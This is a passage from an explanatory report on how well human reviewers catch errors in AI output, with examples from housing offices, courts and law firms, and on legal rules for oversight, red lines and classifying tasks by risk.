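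Alertness may fade quickly too. The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and Beck and colleagues found no lasting effect from showing people three wrong figures, or three right ones, at the start. But expectations affect even AI reviewers. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure. An AI reviewer told the rate was 3% looked up about seven fewer figures per draft than when it was told the true rate.

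A reviewer without the sources, such as an officer who has a letter but not the rent account, can judge only whether the letter sounds right. In the same test, the AI reviewer caught none of the wrong figures when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

Showing a reviewer a source isn't enough if she doesn't read it closely. When the AI was wrong, physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. A link to the right payslip could likewise reassure an officer about a figure that isn't on it.

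Finally, a reviewer may find an error but be unable to correct it. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, expected staff to keep patients' time in rehabilitation within 1% of what an algorithm predicted. The company said that the algorithm did not decide coverage. An employee with that target could know that a frail patient needed another two weeks but have good reason not to say so.

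Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the right figure, but they also changed fewer figures that were already right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the condition gives little protection. Worse, it makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have struggled to defend and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

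Suppose a system wrongly recommends refusing one housing benefit claim in ten. No council would let it issue refusals unchecked, but councillors may well approve it if officials promise that an officer will review every recommendation. If the officer catches a third of the errors, nearly seven claims in 100 will still end in a wrongful refusal, under a system the council might never have bought without the promise of review.

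The usual reply is that review works when somebody has designed and tested it, and there is evidence for this. In *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The programmers fixed 27.8% of silent defects in their first round and 51.4% in their second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain part of the gain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw its accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating calculated from three other AI models. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

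This is a good answer to the claim that review can't work, but it leaves part of Green's argument unanswered. Catching errors in the output doesn't help when the fault is in what the system was built to do. Suppose the council's system marks people down for having moved house often. A diligent officer can confirm that it counted the moves correctly and still approve a refusal that should never have depended on them.

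Green's proposal also relies on testing. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they start. He and his critics therefore disagree more about who must prove that review works, and when, than about whether it can work. An office that tests its reviewers only after the system goes live has already exposed claimants to errors.

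### Errors that got past the people responsible

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. According to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026), it listed 2,184 cases as of its 10 October 2026 update, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. The true number is probably much higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications go unnoticed, and that most American rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions rarely reach the legal databases.

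The count can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Searching for a case's name and number will usually expose an invented case, and searching the judgment will expose a false quotation, but finding a misdescription requires reading the judgment. About 60% of the American cases involved people without lawyers, who often have no colleague to check their work and, as Liu and colleagues note, may have no subscription to a legal database.

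Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. The Los Angeles Times article *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a California dispute in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm repeated them in its own filings and in a draft order, which a judge signed. Each reader seems to have assumed that an earlier one had looked the cases up.

Lawyers have also checked one version of a document and then filed another. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught false quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A Maryland firm researched its cases properly, then used an AI tool to edit the briefs, and the tool altered the quotations (The Daily Record, *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*,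 2026). A Florida lawyer said he had removed the invented cases from a draft, but the uncorrected version reached the court (Hopkins, *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*). Checking the final version against the sources would have prevented all three mistakes.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its system for penalising jobseekers. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the report for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that don't exist, including a book it attributed to one of his colleagues, and contained a made-up quotation from a judge. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. A reviewer at Deloitte or in the government, even one with no expertise in welfare policy, could have caught the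 nonexistent book with a library search and the false quotation by opening the judgment.

HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* describes a case in which the missing source was a video. A US immigration agent gave ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative" of an encounter in which officers had used force. A federal judge noted in a footnote to a 223-page ruling that the report described things that hadn't happened. Use-of-force reports written this way didn't match body-camera footage. A supervisor who read only the report would have seen a fluent account by somebody who was there. She could have seen that it was wrong by checking the footage, or guessed it from the agent's prompt, because most of the detail had to come from somewhere other than that one sentence.

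Hopkins describes a check that worked in *Arbuckle v Tanner*, where AI-generated transcripts of a court hearing carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had never certified the documents. They could not have learned this by rereading the false transcripts.

### What the law counts as involvement

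Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

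These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems, including those that decide on public benefits, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is "solely automated" if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person affected about it, let them give their side, and let them contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive information, such as health records.

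The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained what counts as human review in guidance it revised in March 2023, before the new Act. Reviewers must take an active part, not just a token one, weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator has since been updating its guidance to fit the Act. Hopkins adds that the UK government, in its own guidance, recognises that reviewers need expertise, time and authority.

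Neither law sets a minimum catch rate, so an office can comply fully and still send out most of its wrong letters. A housing officer who reads every file carefully but misses two-thirds of the errors would probably pass the British test. An officer who approves each refusal in 20 seconds would probably fail it, and the council would then be making automated decisions without knowing it and without offering claimants the safeguards those decisions require.

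### A specification for a yellow task

Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and risk management, would send back any risk assessment that lists "human review" as a safeguard without giving details. The table shows what the housing office could write instead for its letters to landlords about a tenant's arrears.

| Question | Answer for the arrears letter |
|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A named officer who knows the arrears rules and did not prompt the draft |
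| Against which sources? | The rent account, the claim file and the current rules, in the original and not in an AI summary |
| How long does it take? | About ten minutes, so no more than 36 letters in a six-hour day |
| What may she change? | Anything. She may also reject the draft and write the letter herself, and has no target for approvals |
| What does the office record? | The exact version she approved, the sources she opened, her changes and her reasons |
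| How does the office measure the catch rate? | With planted errors, as described below |

The officer should know the subject but need not be an AI expert. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects and beginners 16.7%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. She should also write down the amount owed and the decision from the file before she opens the draft, because physicians in the endocrinology experiment were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that they saw early.

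The record of the exact version is meant to prevent what happened in Florida and Louisiana. If anyone edits the letter after the officer approves it, with or without AI, the approval lapses and the letter goes back to her. The office's software should send only the approved version.

To measure the share of errors the officer catches, a colleague copies letters she knows are correct, puts one error in each copy and adds the copies to the officer's queue. The officer knows that the office does this but not which letters are planted. The software must hold back every planted letter, even if the officer approves it, so that none reaches a landlord.

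The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. Suppose half of those mistakes are wrong figures and half are missing paragraphs. If the officer catches 80% of the wrong figures and 30% of the missing paragraphs, her true catch rate is 55%, but a test that used only wrong figures would put it at 80%. The colleague should also include some letters with no errors, to see how often the officer makes a correct letter worse.

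Errors planted to test reviewers should be rare, because an officer who finds one every few letters will be more alert than usual. If one letter in 50 contains a planted error, an office that reviews 1,000 letters a month will have 20 test results after one month and 40 after two. If reviewers catch 24 of the 40 errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%. If they caught six of ten, the interval would be about 30% to 85%, which is too wide to be useful.

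The office can use the result in the formula for when review is worth its cost. If the officer's time costs £36 an hour, a ten-minute check costs £6. On the earlier figures for arrears letters, AI with that check is cheaper than writing by hand only if she catches more than about 43% of the errors. Catching 24 out of 40 would just about justify keeping the letter yellow. If she caught only a third, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the office should go back to writing the letter by hand.

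## Why some work is closed to AI

An institution may mark a task red because its reviewers miss too many of the AI's mistakes, as when the housing office goes back to writing arrears letters by hand. It may also close a task to AI because the person affected has a right to a decision by someone who can explain it and answer for it, because people learn by doing the work, or because the information in it is not allowed to leave the institution.

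Only the duty to answer for a decision supports "never". Errors and learning support "not yet", and confidentiality supports "not with this tool".

### Errors that reviewers would miss

If a better error rate or catch rate would change a red task's colour, the task is red because of errors. Officials can check whether this is their real reason by asking what rate would satisfy them. If no rate would, they have another reason and should write that down instead.

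Legal research shows how this reason can stop applying. In a May 2023 speech published by the Singapore Academy of Law (2025), Menon described a woman without a lawyer who had asked ChatGPT for cases supporting her argument. It gave her five, and the opposing lawyer looked them up and found that none existed. In August 2026, Kwek called hallucination largely "yesterday's problem" for AI tools built for legal research. He gave no error rate, and he chairs the company that runs one such tool. But if he is right, a court that banned AI research in 2023 because of invented cases should reconsider the ban for these tools, though not for chatbots in general.

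Bias is also a kind of error. Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Menon cited a study in which African-American offenders were almost twice as likely as white offenders to be wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. He thought better data could reduce such bias over time, so bias is another reason for "not yet".

A task marked "not yet" for AI can stay closed for decades if evidence is scarce. A council that evacuates a care home once in 20 years cannot measure how often AI would get the decision wrong.

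### A decision that somebody answers for

The Singapore judges have a different reason for keeping decisions red. Kwek argues that a judge's reasons help make the outcome legitimate, because they show the losing party that the judge heard and understood her, and show the public that he considered the case carefully. Kwek also argues that a judge can't fully explain a decision he didn't fully make, so he can't be accountable for one he leaves to AI.

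The case for keeping some decisions closed to AI does not depend on AI making mistakes. Suppose a system could predict with 99% accuracy how a housing office's best officer would decide a claim. A predicted refusal would describe what the officer would probably do without giving a reason to refuse the claim. To contest a refusal, the claimant needs to know which payment the office counted as income and under which rule.

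In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly argues that a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right kind of reasons. An AI's prediction of a good judge's decision, even if accurate, would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

In *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Menon (2024) cites the Australian judge James Allsop's argument that people are loyal to their courts partly because courts are accurate and consistent, and partly because a judge's care over their dispute recognises their dignity. Menon adds that judges sometimes have to choose between equally plausible readings of a law, or decide whether to abandon an established rule. In such cases there may be no correct answer to predict until someone with the authority to decide has chosen one. Chief Justice Niall of Victoria said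 in a speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria that even if AI could replicate the judicial process, courts would still have to ask which tasks they should delegate.

Some of the judges' reasons for keeping AI out could stop applying. Menon says that litigants need a judge's empathy, and cites an experiment in which people watched clips of a fictitious trial and rated a human judge as more empathetic than a robot. Those ratings could change. Xu (2026), in *The New Legal Order*, suggests that today's adults may object to machine judges but that people born since about 2010 may see them differently. A court that keeps AI out only because the public dislikes it has a reason to delay its use but not to rule it out permanently.

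Kwek's argument is also too strong as it stands, because a government minister answers for thousands of decisions she didn't make. But she can ask the official who made a decision for his reasons, correct him and, if necessary, dismiss him. An AI system can give reasons when asked, but they may not be what determined its output, and it can't be held to account for them.

### Human judges are slow and inconsistent

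In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another. The second judge's applicants got a decision from an accountable person, but that did little to make their treatment fair.

The Singapore judges themselves raise doubts about human reasoning. Kwek wonders whether human thinking also relies partly on pattern matching, and Xu isn't sure there is a clear line between explaining and seeming to explain. A judge's stated reasons may not be what led to her decision either.

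These are good reasons not to trust judges' explanations, but not good reasons to stop requiring someone to answer for a decision. A court can also use AI to make its judges more consistent without letting the AI decide cases. Menon suggests analysing trends in judges' decisions to reveal their blind spots and biases.

Delay is a harder objection to reserving decisions for people. According to DW, more than 180,000 Indian cases have been in trial for over 30 years, and a High Court acquitted three men who had spent 38 years in prison for a murder. In 2018 a government paper estimated that clearing the country's backlog would take 324 years. A right to a human decision does little for someone who may die before getting one. The Singapore judges accept this. Xu told Indian judges in April 2026 that "inefficient justice is simply injustice", and Menon has said that courts with tens of millions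 of cases can't realistically insist on ideal processes.

One answer is to guarantee a human decision to anyone who asks for it. "Never" then means only that AI may not make the final decision when someone objects. In his 2023 speech, Menon gave the example of maintenance applications in family proceedings, which are largely arithmetic. A simple, public algorithm could produce a result with brief reasons, and either party could ask a judge to validate it. India already goes further with traffic cases. Xu says its virtual courts have processed tens of millions of them automatically, with no judge or litigant present.

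But a right to ask for a person helps only those who use it. If a system wrongly refuses 50 housing claims and one claimant in five asks for an officer, 40 wrong refusals stand. The office could prevent this by letting the system grant claims but not refuse them. People also cannot always waive the right for others. A parent who accepts an automated custody arrangement also accepts it for the child.

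### Work that people learn from

Kwek worries about lawyers and judges who never have to build an argument from first principles because AI has always written the first draft. Xu says junior lawyers developed their judgement through routine work that AI now does better. Both have considered making people do some work without AI, much as children learn arithmetic before they are allowed to use calculators. Xu fears this won't be practical in law firms, because a senior lawyer would have to keep her juniors from using AI while clients and competitors pressed her to work faster.

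As with calculators, the restriction applies during one stage of a person's training. A new housing officer might write her first 50 award letters without AI and then start using it. To keep the skill, every officer could still write one letter in ten without AI. On the earlier figures, each of those letters costs £9.30 more than an AI draft with a good review, so this would cost £930 for every 1,000 letters the office sends. A council could probably afford that more easily than a law firm, because it has no competitors for this work.

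### Information that may not leave

Xu points out that court records contain medical evidence, criminal histories and trade secrets. A clerk who is barred from pasting them into a public chatbot may still be able to use AI for the same task on a system the court controls. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in China, for example, has a system that works from a ringfenced bank of materials.

A ban on a tool can also end when the tool changes. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI introduced privacy protections. An office that closes a task to AI because of a problem with a particular tool should therefore record which tool it was.

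### What to record beside a red task

| Reason | What red means | What would reopen the question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Not yet | Better test results on the office's own files | Arrears letters, with a weak reviewer |
| Answering for the decision | Never, at least if the person objects | No improvement in the system | Refusing a benefit claim |
| Learning | Not yet, for this person | She has learned the work | A new officer's first award letters |
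| Confidentiality | Not with this tool | An approved tool | Summarising a claimant's medical file |

More than one reason can apply, and the office should record them all. The decision to refuse a benefit claim is red because somebody must answer for it, but officials may also worry about mistakes. If they record only "too many errors", a supplier whose system is wrong in one case in 200 will have a good argument for opening the task to AI. If they write "never" beside summarising medical files when the task only needed a secure tool, officers may go on doing it by hand for years.

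### Red lines set by law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. As adopted in 2024, it bans the use of AI for eight practices:

- using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in the same way;
- scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or has nothing to do with where the data came from;
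- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
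- identifying people remotely in real time by their faces or other biometric data, in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing duties for high-risk systems, but not these bans.

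Human review doesn't make these practices lawful. A council that used social scoring would break the law even if an officer approved every score. Most of the bans therefore don't fit the four reasons, which concern work that somebody legitimately has to do. The ban on inferring emotions comes closest, since the Act's preamble cites doubts about the technology's scientific basis. The rule on predicting crime allows AI to support a person's assessment, but only if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, so an officer's approval of a personality profile isn't enough.

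Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, sets different limits on AI for different parts of a therapist's job. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public, including through AI. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and may help with appointments and billing if the professional remains responsible. In traffic-light terms, therapeutic conversations are red, treatment plans yellow and appointments green. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

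Under California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, health insurers may not let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, so the patient's protection depends on whether the professional actually makes the decision.

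### Advising and deciding

If people nearly always follow an "advisory" AI score, the AI is in effect making the decision, even if the task is labelled red. In a pilot in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak, AI recommended sentences for rape and drug possession, but judges still made the decisions. They followed the AI's recommendation in a third of cases, according to BusinessLive's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022). Some gave lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave heavier ones as a deterrent.

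A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove that officers are failing to catch errors, since people should usually follow a system that is usually right. An office can learn more by comparing that rate with the system's error rate. If officers follow a share *f* of recommendations and a share *p* are wrong, the share of errors they catch can't be higher than (1 − f)/p. Suppose officers follow 98% of recommendations and tests on old files show that 8% are wrong. Even if every rejection was justified, they caught only a quarter of the errors. If only 2% are wrong, they might be catching them all.

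The office can also test this directly with closed files, so that no claimant is affected. It labels a random half of the files "grant" and the other half "refuse". If officers refuse 90% of the files marked "refuse" and 15% of those marked "grant", the label determines the outcome in about three-quarters of cases, and the officers are mostly passing on the system's decision.

European law partly recognises this problem. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so leaving the formal decision to a bank employee doesn't necessarily avoid the rule.

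AI can also shape a decision without recommending one. The Shenzhen court's system extracts the facts, issues and arguments for the judge and offers possible ways to resolve the case. Menon, who visited in November 2025, was impressed and expected it to help China's judges greatly with their caseload. But a judge who reads only what the system has selected may miss a fact that would have changed her decision.

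In Xu's view, a judge who adopts AI reasoning without independent analysis has arguably not exercised the judicial function at all. He distinguishes this from using the reasoning as a starting point for critical judgement, and calls the boundary "real but difficult to police". The English judge Colin Birss seems to have stayed on the right side of it when he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew, recognised that the summary was acceptable, and put it in a judgment. A housing officer who notes her decision before she opens the AI draft is in a similar position.

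### The cost of too much red

Closing a task unnecessarily can harm the people the rule is supposed to protect. With a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes, the arrears letter should be yellow. If the office keeps the task red, ten letters in every 1,000 will be wrong instead of eight, and the office will spend an extra £8,500 on writing the letters. Keeping a task red can also make people wait longer. In an August 2026 lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker argued that lawyers and judges have no choice but to adopt AI, so that they can work faster and more cheaply.

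Staff may also secretly use AI for red tasks, in which case nobody reviews the output as an AI draft. Menon's doubts about detecting AI use apply here, since common software such as Microsoft Word now includes AI, as The Star reported.

A red rating, which bans AI, can cost more than allowing it if staff secretly break the ban, even when the ban would cost less if they obeyed it. On the earlier figures, an arrears letter costs £52 by hand, £59.50 with AI and a reviewer who catches 30% of mistakes, and £80.50 if an officer secretly drafts it with AI and sends it unchecked. If officers do this with more than about 26% of letters, the average cost under the ban rises above £59.50. Allowing AI with the weak review would then be cheaper, provided that officers submit their drafts for review.

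## Whether different people choose the same colour

If one housing officer treats an arrears letter as yellow and her colleague treats it as green, whether a tenant's letter gets checked depends on which of them handles it. The scheme protects tenants equally only if officers who read the same rules choose the same colour, and an office can measure how often they do.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two officers sort the same 100 tasks without talking to each other. Each ends up with 50 green, 30 yellow and 20 red.

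| | Second officer: green | Second officer: yellow | Second officer: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: green | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| First officer: yellow | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| First officer: red | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 tasks (40 + 15 + 15). That figure overstates how much the rules help people agree, because two people who assigned colours at random in these proportions would agree on 38 tasks in 100. They would both choose green for 25% of tasks (0.5 × 0.5), yellow for 9% and red for 4%.

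Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, removes the part that chance would produce. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 0.52

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. By a widely used convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Kappa can be low even when agreement looks high. If each officer made 90 tasks green, five yellow and five red, and they agreed on 85, kappa would be only 0.19, because they would be expected to agree on 81.5 by chance. They would agree that most tasks are green, but rarely on which ones are yellow or red.

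Ordinary kappa also gives a disagreement between green and yellow the same weight as one between green and red. Weighted kappa can count a disagreement between green and red four times as heavily. All 30 disagreements in the table are between neighbouring colours, and weighted kappa is 0.75. If ten of them were between green and red, weighted kappa would fall to 0.51, while ordinary kappa would stay at 0.52.

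These figures measure agreement between officers, which does not prove that the officers are right. Two officers who both forget about the appeal deadline will agree that a refusal letter is green, and a matrix with the faults Cox described can lead everyone to the same wrong ranking.

### The EU's risk classes

The EU's AI Act requires companies to sort whole AI systems in a similar way. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026.

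| Class | Example | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Nobody may use it | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for a ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |
| High risk, by area of use | Software that sorts job applications | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk, in regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | The same | 2 August 2028 |
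| Limited risk | Chatbots | People must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | A tool that summarises documents | Nothing | – |

The postponement of the high-risk duties became law in July 2026. The new dates are fixed, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies shouldn't expect more time if the technical standards are late again.

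In March 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tested the drafts on 106 AI systems for ordinary company functions. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the initiative's staff classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but couldn't decide about the other 42 (40%). The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

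Some functions were easy to classify. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. But seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Many of the unclear cases depended on a phrase in the drafts. For example, being a "safety component" could make a system high-risk, but the team couldn't tell whether the term covered software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, since such software is often not part of the machine.

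The 40% is the share that one team couldn't settle, not the share on which two teams would disagree. appliedAI was also trying to persuade lawmakers to write clearer rules, which gave it some reason to look for doubtful cases. But it named the phrases that caused the doubt, so anyone can check them.

In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a related nonprofit, the appliedAI Institute, repeated the exercise with the final law. Five language models voted on the class of each product offered by 628 German startups, and two people then checked the results. They couldn't classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk product, 26.3% had only transparency duties, and 48.3% were low-risk. The drop from 40% unclear to 11% may be partly due to the law's final wording, but the systems and the method were also different.

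The final labels matched the models' labels for 501 of the 559 startups (a kappa of about 0.84). This is weak evidence of agreement, because the reviewers saw the models' labels before choosing their own. Of the 58 labels the reviewers changed, they moved 57 to a lower class. The models labelled 197 startups high-risk, and 142 had that label after review. Either the models were too cautious or the reviewers were too lenient, but these figures don't show which.

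Raters who really work separately agree less. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, depending on the category and the pair of raters. It was highest for duties to keep documents, which are fairly unambiguous, and lowest where the raters had to judge whether a requirement pointed to a risk specific to AI. They sorted legal clauses rather than office tasks, but an office would probably see the same pattern, with good agreement on whether a letter contains a deadline and worse agreement on whether it is important.

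### Tasks in the UK civil service

The largest set of ratings covers work in the British government. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 civil service job adverts. Eight language models then scored each task from 0 to 1 for the share of it that current AI could perform, and the average was 0.39. Anyone choosing a colour has to make a similar judgement about how well AI would do, although the scores don't determine the colour, since a task that AI can do well may still be red.

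Pairs of models had an average weighted kappa of 0.69. Their rankings of tasks by suitability for AI agreed more closely than their scores for each task. The worst disagreements were mostly over clerical work in junior grades, especially in the courts and tribunals service. Roughly half the models scored these tasks near zero and half scored them high, usually because they differed on whether somebody had to be physically present.

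Fifteen experts in building and testing AI tools for the civil service scored 71 of the tasks using the same instructions. Their average scores correlated strongly with the models' average scores, at 0.89. But the experts often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was only 0.36.

So people as a group agreed with the models much more than individual people agreed with each other. Ledingham and colleagues checked this by splitting the experts at random, 500 times, into groups of eight and seven. The average score of the eight had a correlation of 0.89 with that of the seven, compared with 0.87 for the models' average. Averaging reduces the effect of individual raters' quirks, whether the raters are people or models. An office where one officer colours all the tasks doesn't get this benefit.

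### What workers and students want

Two people can also use the same colours to answer different questions. In 2025, Shao and colleagues compared what workers wanted AI to do with what experts thought it could do. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) describes the four zones that result. In the "green light" zone, workers want to hand over a task and AI can do it. In the "red light" zone, AI can do the task but workers want to keep it. In the "R&D opportunity" zone, workers want help that AI can't yet give. In the "low priority" zone, AI can't help and workers don't want it to.

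A red light in this sense is a preference, not a rule. A housing officer might want AI to decide claims, which would put the task in the green-light zone if AI were good at it. The office would still mark it red, because the claimant needs somebody to answer for the decision.

Dan applied the zones to students on an online master's course in computer science at Georgia Tech. They rated 12 study tasks from 1 to 5 on how much AI should do and how much they used it. Five tasks were in the green-light zone: formatting citations, correcting grammar, summarising articles, summarising class notes and debugging code. Another five, including study plans and emails to teachers, were in the R&D zone because students wanted more help from AI than they were using.

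Dan used the students' own habits in place of experts' ratings, so the labels changed meaning again. A red-light task was now one that students used AI for more than they thought they should. The study also can't show how far the students agreed with one another, because it placed each task by its average rating. If half of them wanted AI to do everything and half wanted it to do nothing, the average would be 3, the same as if they all wanted to share the work with it. Dan also left out 13 of the 57 students because they rarely or never used AI for their courses, and those students might well have wanted more tasks marked red.

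In a 2025 interview study, *"Where's the line? It's an absurd line"*, Corbin, Dawson and colleagues found that university staff and students couldn't agree on where acceptable use of AI in assessed work ends. A student might ask AI to correct a comma, then to smooth a sentence, then to tidy a paragraph, and finally to suggest a better order for her argument. Each request goes only slightly further than the last, so two reasonable teachers could stop her at different points.

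### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements arise because people interpret the same word differently. An officer told not to put "sensitive" information into a chatbot may think of medical records, while her colleague includes any letter with a name on it. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large industrial company used an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems under the Act. Some struggled with the term "safety component", which other EU laws define differently, so knowing one of those laws could lead them to the wrong answer.

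Unclear definitions can also lead people to choose different colours. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but as Schnitzer and colleagues point out, the guidelines don't define the term.

People may also agree on the words but imagine different cases. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, several employees thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and classified it wrongly. An officer colouring "letters to claimants" may picture appointment reminders while her colleague pictures refusals. Job titles are even less reliable. Ledingham and colleagues found that 65% of the variation in scores was between tasks in the same role, and that profession and grade together explained only 4%.

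Two officers who imagine the same letter and expect the same errors can still differ about how much risk to accept. On the earlier figures, checking award letters is worth its cost only if a mistake does more than £250 of harm. An officer who puts the harm at £200 will choose green, and one who puts it at £300 will choose yellow. No definition will resolve this disagreement, so whoever is responsible for the service has to decide.

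The last cause is self-interest. An officer who would have to do the reviews has a reason to choose green, while a manager who would be blamed for a bad letter but wouldn't have to check any has a reason to choose yellow. Companies face a similar choice under the AI Act. A study for the Commission estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on making one high-risk product comply, which is a strong reason to classify the product as low-risk. Yet appliedAI expected companies that were in doubt to choose high-risk to be safe, while the European institutions it spoke to thought most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. None of these studies tested how much such incentives change people's answers.

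When officers choose different colours for the same task, their office can often find out why by having each write down the case they had in mind and the harm they feared. If an officer chooses a different colour after seeing a colleague's example, the two were imagining different cases. If both describe the same case and the same harm, they probably disagree about the risk or about who will check the result.

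### Testing the remedies

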